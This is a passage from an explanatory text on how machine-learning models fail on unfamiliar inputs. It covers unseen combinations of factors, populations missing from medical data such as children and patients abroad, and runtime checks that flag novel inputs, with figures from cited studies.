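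This is good evidence for these models and datasets because the comparisons are closely matched. The researchers say they can only speculate about the cause of the effect. They also ran a small test with Llama-3.2, a language model, on arithmetic with playing cards. Training covered two special rules separately, and the test required both at once. The model solved 12.33% of the problems when it reasoned in continuous internal states and 4.87% when it reasoned in words. Both methods failed on more than 87% of the problems, so the test is weak evidence about language models in general.

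Incomplete labels in training also make models worse at handling unseen combinations. When Farid and colleagues omitted each factor from the training descriptions 10% of the time, far less often than captions on real images do, even DiT failed on several unseen combinations, although the test descriptions were complete.

### More data or more combinations

In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) tested whether extra data helps when it contains no new combinations. They trained a standard vision network from scratch on images that combined values of two factors. With four times as many images of the same combinations, accuracy was still 60–80% lower on unseen combinations than on familiar ones.

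This result is weaker evidence against scale than it looks. The experiment used three values per factor and showed each value in only one training combination, as with red circles, blue squares and green triangles. The network could not learn from the labels which feature was the colour and which was the shape, so no amount of such data could have been enough.

Varying the number of training combinations is more informative. Uselis and colleagues found that a network trained on less than about 10% of all combinations did no better than chance on the rest. With 25–75%, it got 60–80% of unseen combinations right, and above 75% it exceeded 90% on most datasets. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the test combinations to choose the best version of each network. Training on three quarters of all combinations is also demanding, since for pairs of approved drugs it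 would mean covering about 2.9 million pairs.

Success on unseen combinations can also vary when the share of combinations covered in training stays the same. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), a simulated robot learned commands made of a verb, an adjective and a noun, always from a third of the possible combinations. With 6 verbs, 6 adjectives and 5 nouns, it succeeded on 85.1% of the unlearned commands. With 4, 4 and 3, it succeeded on 29%. Each verb appeared in about ten learned commands in the larger vocabulary, compared with four in the smaller one. Perhaps a model can reuse a word in new combinations once it has learned it alongside enough different words, as happened with "jump" in SCAN. But the robot with the larger vocabulary also learned from 60 commands instead of 16, so the experiment can't show whether the variety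 of combinations for each word or the total number of commands made the difference.

Older results on language suggest that more training data can help too. *-CFQ* (2020) tested models on questions generated from a grammar and found that unseen combinations remained hard at every training set size, although errors kept falling as the sets grew. This probably does not contradict Uselis and colleagues, because enlarging a varied dataset usually adds some new combinations, whereas adding more pictures of red circles does not. A controlled grid can vary scale and diversity separately, but the two tend to grow together when developers collect more of the web.

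### Must the parts sit at right angles?

Some researchers have asked what internal structure a model needs to handle new combinations. A vision model typically turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which we can picture as a point in space. A simple classifier, the linear readout, then uses a flat boundary through that space to separate, for example, red from blue.

An image embedding is additive if it is the sum of one part for colour and one part for shape. The embedding of a blue square then equals that of a blue circle plus that of a red square minus that of a red circle. Uselis and colleagues proved in 2025 that, if the embedding is additive and its parts are sufficiently independent, seeing each colour and each shape in two combinations can be enough to classify all the others. The combinations must be linked, however. If two of the colours occur only with two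 of the shapes, and the remaining colours only with the remaining shapes, the data do not determine the embedding of a colour from one group combined with a shape from the other.

That result says additivity is enough. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, argue that it is also necessary, and that the changes for different factors must be at right angles. Their proof covers factors with two values each and has these premises:

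1. **Training.** The embedding is fixed, and training adjusts only a linear readout. The usual training method then approaches the boundary with the widest possible margin between the two classes.
2. **Divisibility.** For every combination, some region of the space exists that the readout assigns to it.
3. **Transferability.** After training on any permitted subset of combinations, the readout classifies all of them correctly.
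4. **Stability.** Readouts trained on different permitted subsets give the same probabilities for every image.

The permitted subsets are either all those with just over half of the combinations, or all those made up of one combination and every other that differs from it in a single factor. With two colours and two shapes, the permitted subsets under either rule are those with three of the four combinations.

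An invented example shows why additivity alone is not enough. The red circle is at (0, 0), the blue circle at (1, 0), the red square at (1, 1) and the blue square at (2, 1). This embedding is additive because changing red to blue always adds (1, 0) and changing circle to square always adds (1, 1). The line x − y = 0.5 separates red from blue. If we train on everything except the blue square, the widest-margin boundary is that line, and the readout classifies the blue square correctly. If we leave out only the blue circle instead, the widest-margin boundary is x = 1.5, halfway between the two squares, and the readout misclassifies the blue circle as red.

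The problem arises because the four points form a parallelogram without right angles. If we move the squares to (0, 1) and (1, 1), the points form a rectangle, and training on any three of them gives the boundary x = 0.5. The proof generalises this example. Under stability, every training point must lie exactly at the edge of the margin, so changing the shape does not change a point's distance from the colour boundary. This implies additivity and right angles.

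The theorem proves that a model meeting all four premises must have this geometry if each factor has two values. Uselis and colleagues also prove the converse for two-valued factors. A separate theorem shows that an embedding needs at least as many dimensions as there are factors, however many values each factor has.

The word "requires" in the title holds only under conditions stricter than most users need. Stability requires identical probabilities from every permitted subset, which the researchers call an idealisation, and transferability allows no errors. A model that gets 95% of new combinations right violates these premises, so the theorem does not apply to it. The theorem also assumes a fixed embedding, which Uselis and colleagues list as a limitation. In practice, developers train the embedding too, usually once and on a single dataset.

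They then measured how close existing models come to the predicted geometry. The models included CLIP and SigLIP, which learn from images and captions on the web, and DINO, which learns from images alone. Sums of separate parts explained 40–60% of the relevant variation in the embeddings, compared with 12–42% for a random baseline. The cosine between changes in different factors, which is zero at a right angle, averaged 0.09–0.12, compared with 0.32 for an untrained network. Models with more additive embeddings did better on unseen combinations when readouts were trained on 10% of the combinations.

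This last finding is a correlation across models. Better training data might make embeddings more additive and separately improve accuracy. To show that the geometry itself helps, someone would have to change it while holding the rest of the training constant. The measurements also use factors with many values. The researchers extended the theorem to these from two-valued factors without proving that it still holds.

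### Language models trained on known mixtures

The cleanest way to test a language model on unseen combinations is to control all of its training data. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) did this with two operations, "traversal" and "shift". The researchers pretrained models on data mixtures that contained each operation separately, some of which also contained the two in combination. They then applied reinforcement learning with GRPO and tested the models on a shift followed by a traversal.

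Models that had seen only the separate operations in pretraining did not learn to combine them, even when reinforcement learning used combined tasks. When combined tasks made up 2.5% of the pretraining data, models reached 75% exact matches. Similarly, in SCAN, a few composed examples of "jump" accounted for most of the improvement.

Other experiments seem to contradict this. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) tested models on puzzles that require combining given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. The reinforcement-learning data excluded every puzzle whose solution had the form A/B + C or extended that form to four numbers, but the models learned to solve such puzzles anyway. After training on puzzles with three and four numbers, a model with 1.5 billion parameters also solved nearly 70% of puzzles with five numbers and about 40% with six in at least one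 of 32 attempts.

*Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems joined into one and tested them on chains of three. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 74% accuracy, compared with 46% after the same kind of training on single problems. For a model with 14 billion parameters, accuracy was 80%, compared with 70%.

The results probably differ because the researchers withheld combinations at different stages of training. In the first experiment, a combination could be absent from everything the model had read. In the other two, the researchers controlled only the last stage of training, and a model that has read ordinary text has almost certainly seen a fraction followed by a plus sign and problems with several steps. Reinforcement learning may then strengthen an ability that began with a small amount of earlier exposure. This explanation fits all three experiments, but the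 models and tasks also differ, and the first experiment used only one very simple composition.

### What a web-trained model has already seen

For most large models, nobody outside the developer can list the training data, and even with access to the data, it is hard to list the combinations it contains. Uselis and colleagues counted adjectives and nouns that occur together in the captions of LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. Most of the possible pairs never occurred, and pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or absent. But because the count covers only words, it can miss combinations that appear in the images. For example, someone may have captioned a photograph of a tiny seat "my new chair".

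A model that draws an astronaut riding a horse may have combined two familiar parts or seen such a picture in training, so the drawing is weak evidence that it can handle new combinations. The same doubt affects comparisons between models. Uselis and colleagues found in 2025 that pretrained vision models did better on unseen combinations than a network trained from scratch, while Camposampiero and colleagues found that pretrained models generally did worse. The first group kept the features of several pretrained models fixed, including large ones such as CLIP, and the second retrained smaller models that had learned from a standard set of labelled photographs. The conflict may be due to these differences in method, but also to CLIP's training on web images, which could have included some of the "unseen" combinations.

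Claims of failure have a similar weakness, because a model that gets a new combination wrong may never have learned the parts. In *KamonBench*, Sproat and Peluchetti (2026) generated Japanese family crests, each made of a motif, its arrangement or modification, and usually a surrounding frame. They gave two large commercial models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.4, five labelled examples and asked them to describe 20 new crests in the traditional terminology. Claude got none right and GPT got one. The models sometimes named a frame or a motif correctly, but there are thousands of possible motifs, and many errors may come from missing vocabulary. Sproat and Peluchetti note that nobody can audit how much such models had already seen of these crests.

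Researchers who trained their own models could compare test crests by whether their combination of frame and motif had been in the training data. A simple readout of one model's features identified the motif in 97% of crests with familiar pairings and 70% of crests with new ones. This gap probably overstates the effect of novelty, because the familiar pairings also tend to contain the motifs the model learned better. The average motif appeared in fewer than five training crests, and a common motif is more likely than a rare one to have appeared with any particular frame.

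When a model's web training data is unknown, researchers can hold it constant by starting from the same model in each test. Sproat and Peluchetti took Qwen3-VL-4B, an open model already trained on large amounts of other data, and trained it on crests under different splits. On an ordinary test set, it described 55% of the crests correctly. When they withheld certain pairs of modifier and motif from training, but kept every individual modifier and motif, it correctly described 28% of the crests with those pairs. The model's earlier training was the same in both tests, so it cannot explain the drop. Even with that training, the model depended heavily on seeing the particular pairs.

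## Populations missing from the data

A group of people can be rare in the development data or absent from it. A tool's errors on a rare group appear in the test results, though an average may hide them. If the group is absent, the test results contain none of the tool's errors on that group.

Suppose a diagnostic tool is right for 60% of a group that makes up 2% of a hospital's patients, and for 92% of everyone else. Its overall accuracy is

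0.02 × 60% + 0.98 × 92% = 91.4%

If the test set left the group out, the developers would report 92%. The difference is about 0.6 percentage points. With 1,000 test patients, the overall figure has a standard error of about 0.9 points, so nobody could tell from it whether the group had been tested.

Reporting accuracy separately for each group roughly solves the problem for a rare group, but not for an absent one, which has no results to report. A thousand patients would include about 20 from the rare group, and the tool would be correct for 12 of them. The 95% confidence interval for its accuracy in that group would run from about 36% to 81%, which is very wide but still well below 92%.

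The average also depends on where people use the tool. In a hospital where the same group makes up 30% of patients, overall accuracy would be 82.4%, even though accuracy within each group is unchanged. Researchers call a change in the groups' shares subpopulation shift, and *ProME* (2026) points out that the shares can change while the cases within each group stay the same. Many researchers therefore report the accuracy on the worst group, here 60%. But this figure covers only the groups in the test set, so leaving out the 2% would raise it to 92%.

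A good overall score can be misleading when software is used on a population it was not developed for. Laborie and colleagues summarise a 2024 study that tested a program for reading chest X-rays, developed for adults, on children. Its AUC was at least 0.973 for each of four conditions. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the condition gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But at the usual threshold the program found half of the collapsed lungs in children under two. Lowering the threshold raised this to 60%.

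### Applying results to a different mix of patients

If a result varies with a recorded trait z, such as age, we can predict the average outcome in a population with a different mix of ages:

P*(y) = Σ P(y|z) P*(z)

Here P(y|z) is the share of patients with trait z in the development data who had outcome y, and P*(z) is the share of the new population with that trait. The sum runs over all values of z in the new population.

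Suppose a trial finds that a drug cures 70% of patients under 65 and 50% of those aged 65 to 80. If 80% of its participants were under 65, its overall cure rate was 66%. For a clinic where only 40% of patients are under 65 and the rest are 65 to 80, the formula gives a predicted cure rate of 0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 50%, or 58%. The clinic can calculate this from its patients' ages without knowing their outcomes.

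Now suppose that 40% of the clinic's patients are under 65, 50% are 65 to 80, and 10% are over 80, and that the trial had no participants over 80. For that group, P(y|z) is the number cured divided by the number treated, which is 0/0, so the formula is undefined. The weights c/π(x) that correct for uneven selection also fail for this group.

The trial still puts bounds on the clinic's overall cure rate. The two younger groups contribute 53 percentage points and the over-80s contribute between 0 and 10, so the rate is between 53% and 63%. That range is as wide as the missing group's share of patients, and it may be narrow enough for a manager planning for the whole clinic. For an 85-year-old deciding whether to take the drug, the cure rate could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. An analyst who drops the over-80s and rescales the other groups will get 59%, which looks like a normal estimate but assumes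 that the over-80s are cured at the same average rate as the younger patients.

### When the records omit something important

The formula also assumes that P(y|z) is the same in both populations. This can be false even if neither has changed.

In an invented example, people catch an infection from untreated wells. Among patients with a fever, 40% of those who drink well water have the infection, compared with 2% of the others. In one town, 5% of patients with a fever drink well water, so the infection rate among patients with a fever is 0.05 × 40% + 0.95 × 2%, or 3.9%. In a second town, half of them drink well water, and the rate is 21%. If the records don't include water source, a model fitted in the first town will underestimate the risk in the second by a factor of about five.

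In general, if x is the recorded input and u is the unrecorded trait,

P(y|x) = Σ P(y|x,u) P(u|x)

The first factor on the right is the same in both towns, but the second differs. If the water source were recorded, the towns would differ only in how often each kind of patient occurs. This is covariate shift, which the reweighting formula could handle. Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019), in *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, list unobserved variables among the causes of unequal performance and suggest identifying the affected groups and measuring more about them.

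Results should therefore carry over to a new population if the records include the factors that make its outcomes different, and if the development data cover the values that occur there. Developers can check the second condition by comparing, for example, the ages or diagnoses in the development data with those in the new population. The first condition is harder to check, and developers cannot use the development data to detect that it fails for a group missing from those data.

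### Withholding subpopulations from image models

Hospitals differ in many ways besides their patients, but with photographs, researchers can withhold a subpopulation and keep everything else the same. Santurkar, Tsipras and Mądry (2020) did this in *BREEDS* using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They grouped its labels into broader classes, such as "dog", and randomly divided the labels in each class between training and testing. A model might learn "dog" from poodles and terriers and then be tested on Dalmatians.

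In most cases the models' accuracy dropped by more than 30% on the withheld subpopulations, while people's accuracy dropped very little. The researchers tested people by showing them photographs from two unnamed classes and asking them to sort new ones. In the same two-way test, the best model was more accurate than people on familiar subpopulations but less accurate on withheld ones. This comparison favours people, who have probably seen a Dalmatian before, even if they don't know that the class is "dog".

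Retraining only the model's last layer on the withheld subpopulations recovered much of the lost accuracy, so the earlier layers had evidently learned features that were useful for recognising them. But this fix requires labelled pictures of those subpopulations, so it can't help when developers have none. Training methods that protect models against noise or deliberate tampering improved accuracy by a few percentage points at most.

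Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets. They write the training distribution as Σ α_g P_g, where P_g describes the cases in group g and α_g is the group's share. In use, the shares are β_g instead. A rare group has a small α_g, while an absent one has α_g = 0 and β_g above zero. Many of the methods give rare cases extra weight. The table shows the percentage correct on the worst group for one dataset with a rare group and two with absent ones:

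| Dataset | Smallest training group | Ordinary training | Reweighting | Best listed method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | 506 images | 41.7 | 73.7 | 75.8 |
| NICO++ (photographs) | none | 35.0 | 25.0 | 38.0 |
| Living-17 (from BREEDS) | none | 27.7 | 27.7 | 33.1 |

Reweighting raised accuracy by 32 points on CheXpert, although it balanced only the diagnoses and used no information about patients' groups. On NICO++ it lowered accuracy. The largest gain on Living-17 was five points, but that was the best of many attempts, and two thirds of the worst group was still misclassified. Yang and colleagues conclude that the field had made no progress on absent groups.

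They also found that models did consistently better on the groups where they performed worst after pretraining on larger and more varied image collections. Perhaps those collections contained some of what the smaller datasets lacked.

These benchmarks are several years old, but much of the later work still concerns rare groups. Rudner, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the GAP*, use a small dataset with group labels and weight each group in proportion to (N/N_g)^γ, where N is the size of that dataset, N_g is the number of cases from the group, and γ is at least 1. This improved results on standard tests, but they state that they are concerned with groups represented in the data. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) studies how each group's share of the training data affects performance, and cites a finding that equal shares are not always best.

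Artificial images are another possible remedy. Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024), in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*, trained a model to generate medical images and added them to the real ones. In one test, the real training data included at most 100 skin images from the underrepresented sex. Adding artificial images improved the detection of high-risk conditions by 27% on patients similar to those in the training data and by 64% on patients from elsewhere, compared with a model trained without them.

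The image generator had learned from unlabelled pictures of those other patients, so they were not truly absent from the data. In another test, on tissue samples from a new hospital, accuracy rose by 48.5% relative to the basic model. Most of that gain came from randomly altering the colours of the training images, and adding artificial images improved accuracy by only 3.2% over colour changes alone. Ktena and colleagues do not offer the method as a replacement for collecting representative data. A generator trained without scans of infants has no better source of information about infants than the classifier has.

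It is also unsafe to estimate accuracy on a new group from unlabelled data. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested methods for doing this. They failed on datasets where group membership was strongly but misleadingly correlated with the label, though they worked reasonably well without such correlations.

### Patients in another city or country

Medical researchers can rarely vary the population while holding everything else constant. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) reviewed studies of AI tools that regulators had approved or clinics were already using. They searched the medical literature from 1998 to January 2024, using language models to screen the papers and checking the results manually. They found 510 suitable studies but excluded 339 that gave too little information about patients or performance. The remaining 171 covered 209,772 patients.

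Chen and colleagues compared the accuracy of AI and human practitioners on the same cases within each study:

| Patients | AI | Practitioners | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 81.7% | 77.8% | below 0.001 |
| From the country or city where the tool was developed | 82.9% | 77.3% | below 0.001 |
| From another country or city | 74.1% | 76.3% | 0.45 |
| From lower-middle-income countries | 76.7% | 82.2% | 0.48 |

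The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if AI and practitioners were equally accurate. Outside the settings where they were developed, the tools were almost nine points less accurate, while practitioners' accuracy was only one point lower. This suggests that something about the cases was harder for the tools, and that the cases were not much harder in general. But the comparison is imperfect because the rows come from different studies of different diseases.

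When the tools lost their advantage, the studies could not distinguish them from practitioners (p = 0.45). This is weaker than Chen and colleagues' claim that the tools keep human-level performance, because failing to detect a difference does not show that the two are equal. In lower-middle-income countries the tools were 5.5 points behind, a gap as large as their lead at home. The gap is not statistically significant, but only about eight of the cohorts came from those countries, too few to detect anything except a very large difference. No study came from a low-income country.

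"Another country or city" is also a crude measure of novelty. A patient from the next city may closely resemble thousands in the training data, and many of these patients would therefore not count as out-of-distribution inputs in the sense used here. The tools' earlier studies may also have missed nearby groups. When studies didn't report race, the reviewers inferred it from the country, so the results for racial groups are particularly weak.

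Moving a tool to another hospital changes the equipment, the diagnostic codes and local practice along with the patients. Kelly and colleagues describe a chest X-ray model whose specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly cleared, ranged from 57% to 100% across five datasets at the same threshold. They also mention a pneumonia model that learned to recognise hospital equipment and departments, and associated portable X-ray machines with the disease. Such a model may fail in a new country because the machines are different. Practitioners' performance also varies between places, and Chen and colleagues warn that where specialists are few and overworked, a tool can match them without being good enough.

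Wongveerasin, Tongdee and Saiviroonporn (2024, *Deep learning for tubes and lines detection in critical illness*) trained a prize-winning model on a public dataset to judge whether breathing tubes, feeding tubes and central venous lines were correctly placed. Its AUC was 0.967 on test images from that dataset, but 0.70 on 303 intensive-care patients at a hospital in Bangkok.

Part of the drop came from images that were also hard for doctors, or from doubtful reference answers, rather than from unfamiliar patients. The model scored only 0.54 on feeding tubes, but two senior residents scored only about 0.6 on the same images. There were just 39 feeding tubes, and a third of them were not fully visible. On breathing tubes, the residents scored 0.83 and 0.85 while a slightly modified version of the model scored 0.71, so the model did have a problem there. The researchers partly solved it by measuring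 the distance from the tip of the tube to the point where the windpipe divides, and correcting the model when it disagreed with an anatomical rule based on that distance. This raised the score to 0.86. The rule could carry over to Bangkok, even though the learned patterns did not, because the definition of a well-placed tube was the same there.

### Tools for adults used on children

In *From Adults to Children*, Inácio, Proença and Neves (2026) studied eight image models, including six foundation models pretrained on large collections. They adapted each model to adult chest X-rays in three ways (retraining the last layer, a larger part or the whole model), then tested it on children's X-rays.

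Every version did worse on children, by between 10 and 41 percentage points of AUC. One of the best scored 92% on adults and 80% on children. The worst scored 81% on adults and 39% on children, so on average it ranked sick children below healthy ones more often than not. Retraining all of that model on the same adult images raised its score on children to 68%, but for some other models, retraining more of the model made the results on children worse. A high score on adults did not reliably mean a small drop on children.

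The adults and children came from different datasets, and Inácio and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate age from other differences. In the adult training data, an image counted as showing a disease if any of three radiologists reported it, while each child's image had only one reader. Some diseases were also rare among the children, which makes the averages less reliable. The researchers kept children out of the adaptation data, but the earlier pretraining may have included children's X-rays.

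Comparing children of different ages within one dataset removes part of this problem. *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* made this comparison using models that detect an enlarged heart, each trained on one of four adult datasets. With all four training datasets, false alarms among healthy children under 11 were more frequent the younger the child. Adjusting the images' contrast did not fix this. A difference in equipment between the adult and children's datasets would not easily explain the trend with age. A plausible explanation is that a healthy infant's heart takes up more of the chest than an adult's, so it looks enlarged by adult standards.

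The same dependence on age shows where results do carry over. Laborie and colleagues report a 2015 study of a program that outlined the lungs on X-rays, before and after researchers adapted it to children's lung shapes. The figures are Dice scores, as percentages:

| Age | Adult version | Adapted version |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 | 36.8 | 86.0 |
| 2 to 11 | 83.2 | 92.5 |
| 11 to 18 | 93.8 | 94.5 |

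The original reached 95.4 on adults, and adapting it for teenagers was hardly worth the effort. A 2023 study of neural networks for the same task found that training on adult data worked as well as training on children's data for children aged two and over, but much worse for younger children. A warning or an assurance about children as a whole would therefore be too broad.

Two of the 20 studies in the review found no loss of performance in children. One tested a program that classifies thyroid lumps as cancerous or harmless. Its AUC was 0.91 to 0.93 in children from South Korea and the United States, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 in earlier studies of adults. However, the researchers left out 18 lumps without a definite diagnosis, so the result applies only to clear cases. The organ alone is evidently not enough to predict whether a tool will work in children, since another thyroid program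 found cancers as often in children as in adults but cleared 36% of harmless lumps instead of 52%.

The other study tested software that outlines organs in the head and neck for radiotherapy. The software did equally well on adults and children who lay on their backs, the usual position. For patients of any age who lay face down or turned, its Dice score for some organs fell to between 0 and 0.1. Position therefore mattered more than age, and a developer who looked only for missing populations would have overlooked it.

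Regulators' labels do not reliably show whether anyone tested a tool on children. Laborie and colleagues cite a 2024 count of 149 AI devices labelled for use in children. The validation data included children for 28 of them and came only from adults for 22. There was no information for the other 99.

### Why studies exclude people

Drug trials commonly exclude children, pregnant women, very old people and patients with several illnesses, partly for safety. When little is known about a new drug, it makes sense to try it on people who are likely to survive an unexpected reaction, and not to expose a fetus to it.

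Excluding people also makes the estimate more precise. In a trial that compares two groups, the number of patients required is proportional to the variance of the outcome. If including patients with other illnesses raised the standard deviation from 10 to 15, the trial would need 2.25 (1.5²) times as many patients to measure the same average effect equally precisely. A smaller trial costs less and finishes sooner, which benefits patients waiting for the drug.

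Researchers also leave out some groups because obtaining consent raises ethical difficulties and adds paperwork. Young children and people with severe dementia cannot agree to the risks themselves, so someone else has to decide for them.

Some groups are missing although nobody wanted to exclude them. *From Adult Renal Masses to Pediatric Wilms Tumors* (2026) explains that scans of childhood cancers are scarce because the cancers are rare and because it is hard to gather scans from many hospitals and have experts label them. In the study of tubes and lines, the researchers excluded four of 307 patients for being under 18. This was reasonable, since four patients are too few to support useful conclusions about children, but it means the published result applies only to adults.

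Doctors often have to treat the kinds of patients that studies exclude. "Lack of children in public medical imaging data" notes that children may receive drugs and devices designed for adults, with unknown risks, and argues that AI tools create the same problem. Leaving children out of a drug trial protects them from the trial's risks, but if they later take the drug in ordinary care, they are monitored less closely and the results may not be collected systematically.

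Cleaning data can also make a treatment or tool look better than it is. One study of pneumonia in children excluded X-rays with two or more devices, such as tubes or pacemakers, over the lungs. This makes the remaining images easier to interpret, but patients with several tubes are often the sickest. Similarly, a trial that excludes people who take other drugs will provide little evidence about older patients, many of whom take several.

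Whether exclusion is justified therefore depends on how doctors will use the drug after the study. The argument from safety is strong for a first trial, when doctors are still looking for a safe dose. It is much weaker if doctors will certainly prescribe the drug to the excluded group, because any risks that the study could have found under supervision will then be found in ordinary patients, if at all. Precision is the weakest of these reasons when the excluded patients will be the main users, since a precise estimate for other people does not show how the drug will affect these patients.

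## Recognising an unfamiliar input in use

Developers rarely know every gap in their data, but they can add a check that runs while the system is in use. The check compares new inputs with the development data, or examines how the model responds to them, and flags any that look unfamiliar. It doesn't require the correct answer for an input, so it can run on every one. The usual checks differ in which kinds of novelty they miss: values beyond the tested range, new combinations or missing populations.

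### Range limits

The simplest check tests one variable at a time. Developers record the lowest and highest values of each variable in their data, and the check flags any new value outside that range. Applied to the shuttle's flight record, it would have flagged a launch at 31°F.

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, used range limits with software that finds the runway in a camera image during landing. One set covers the aircraft's position and attitude, such as a maximum roll of 10° either way. Another covers four properties of the image: brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and the amount of edges. The image limits exclude the most extreme values in the training images, such as the outermost 1%.

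Cutting off the extremes makes a limit less dependent on one odd record, but it also produces false alarms, which increase with the number of checks. Four independent checks that each flag 1% of familiar inputs would together flag 3.9%, and a hundred would flag 63%.

Range limits check each variable separately, so they miss new combinations of values that are each within range. They detect a population missing from the development data only if its members have unusual values in some recorded variable. An infant's weight would trigger an alarm in a tool built for adults, but a patient who drinks well water would not if the records omit water source.

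### Distance from the data

Height and arm span might have a correlation of 0.9. If both are standardised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the point (2, 2) represents a tall person with long arms, and (2, −2) represents an equally tall person with very short arms. If both variables range from −3 to 3 in the data, both people fall within the limits. Both points are also the same straight-line distance from the centre, about 2.8.

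The Mahalanobis distance d takes into account how much the data vary in each direction. For two standardised variables with correlation ρ,

d² = (x² − 2ρxy + y²) / (1 − ρ²)

For (2, 2) this gives 0.8/0.19, or 4.2, so d is about 2.1. For (2, −2) it gives 15.2/0.19, or 80, so d is about 8.9. If the data follow a two-dimensional bell curve, about 12% of ordinary people are farther out than the first person, and practically nobody is as far out as the second. With more variables, the check uses the mean of each variable and a table of how each pair varies together. Leverage is a rescaled version of d².

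This check combines all the variables into one number, so it is much better than range limits at finding odd combinations. But it treats the data as a single cluster. Suppose half the patients in a dataset are newborns of about 4 kg and half are adults of about 70 kg. The mean is 37 kg, so a child of 37 kg has a distance of zero, although nobody in the data weighs close to that.

The distance can also miss combinations of three conditions. Suppose every patient on record takes either none of three drugs or exactly two of them, and all four possibilities are equally common. No two of the drugs are then correlated. A new patient who takes all three has a distance of √3, the same as every patient on record.

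### Density and counts

A density estimate measures how common similar inputs are in the development data. One method places a small bump at every data point and adds up the bumps. At 37 kg the total would be close to zero, so the check would flag the input. For yes-or-no conditions, the developer can count the records with the same combination, and there are none for the patient on three drugs.

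Braat, Buermann and colleagues (2025), in *What Did I Learn?*, built such a count for automated driving. They described each moment of driving as a network of lanes, crossings and vehicles, and searched it for nine patterns, such as approaching an intersection or having a vehicle behind. If c training scenes contain the same set of patterns as the current one, and n scenes would be enough, then

coverage = min(n, c) / n

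They multiplied coverage by 1 minus a complexity score because they assumed that a complicated scene takes more practice. If a scene has 500 matches and 2,000 would be enough, its coverage is 0.25. If its complexity is 0.2, its final score is 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2.

Braat and colleagues trained a model to plan a car's path using data from Singapore and tested it in Boston. The familiarity score's correlation with four measures of error was between −0.09 and −0.10. More familiar scenes therefore tended to have smaller errors, but the score explained only about 1% of the variation in error, far too little to decide whether to trust a particular plan. The patterns also left out traffic lights, signs and which side of the road the traffic used, although Singapore drives on the left and Boston on the right. Because a count can identify a rare combination only if its parts have been listed, it could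 not identify rare combinations involving these features.

Without such a list, density is hard to estimate for inputs with many variables. Most new images have no training image near them in pixel space, so small bumps around the training images would make nearly every new image look unfamiliar. Wider bumps would reduce the alarms but would also cover some of the gaps in the training data.

### The applicability domain in chemistry

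Chemists use statistical models to predict a molecule's properties, such as its toxicity, from its structure. A model's applicability domain is the set of inputs for which they consider its predictions reliable. The OECD advises that a model should have a clearly defined domain before a regulator relies on it.

Chemists have not settled on one method for drawing the boundary. They use range limits, the convex hull, Mahalanobis distance, density, leverage and the spread between several models' predictions. They also measure how similar a new molecule is to those in the training data. One such measure, Tanimoto similarity, is the number of structural features that two molecules share, divided by the number that at least one of them has. If one molecule has features A, B, C and D and another has C, D and E, they share two features out of five, so their similarity is 0.4. A chemist might accept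 a prediction only if at least one training molecule is similar enough to the new one.

The user then gets a prediction and is told whether the molecule is in the domain. This is good practice because users don't have to guess the model's limits. But a small change in structure can greatly change a molecule's effect, so a prediction inside the domain can still be wrong. A check on the molecule also cannot detect a new species. If the model was trained on toxicity tests on fish, a familiar molecule would pass even if the user wanted to know its effect on birds.

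### A model's own uncertainty

Another kind of check uses the model's output. An image classifier computes a score z for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(k) = exp(z(k)) / Σ exp(z(j))

One check flags an input as unfamiliar if the classifier's highest class probability is too low. It takes almost no extra computation, but the classifier has to divide all of the probability among the classes it knows, with no share for inputs that belong to none of them.

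Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small network to distinguish cars from trucks and then showed it dogs. The network confidently classified many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence was distributed almost exactly as for real trucks, so no confidence threshold could have separated dogs from trucks.

A model's confidence can increase with distance from the data. The curve fitted to the shuttle's O-ring damage gave a prediction closer to certainty at 31°F than at 53°F, the coldest launch in the data, so a check on confidence would have been more likely to accept the prediction for 31°F.

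Comparing several models' predictions can help identify unfamiliar inputs. If one model assigns 100% probability to an image showing a cat and another assigns 100% to a dog, their average is 50% for each, the same as if both models had assigned 50% to each. Researchers call the first kind of uncertainty epistemic, because it concerns which model is right, and the second aleatoric, because it comes from the input itself. An alarm based on disagreement does not respond to aleatoric uncertainty, so it is less likely to flag a familiar but blurred photograph. It still misses any new input on which all the models make the same mistake.

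### Distance in learned features

Developers can also measure distance in the features that a neural network computes from each image. They calculate the Mahalanobis distance from a new image's features to the average for each class, and flag the image if even the nearest average is too far away. This avoids much of the problem with pixels, because two photographs of the same object can have similar features even when almost every pixel differs.

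However, the network learns features for its own task, and these may not separate unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones. In another test, Li and colleagues trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks. It classified these with 95% accuracy, but its features for dogs almost entirely overlapped those for cats. Feature distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks without learning what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

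The same could happen with any of the three forms of novelty. A network can ignore an unusual size, combination or type of patient if that difference didn't matter in training, and a check on the network's features will then miss it.

### Do these checks ask the right question?

Li and colleagues argue that these failures have no simple fix. Feature distance measures whether the network's internal representation of an input is unusual, and uncertainty measures whether the classifier's output fails to clearly favour one known class. Neither directly measures whether the input is unfamiliar.
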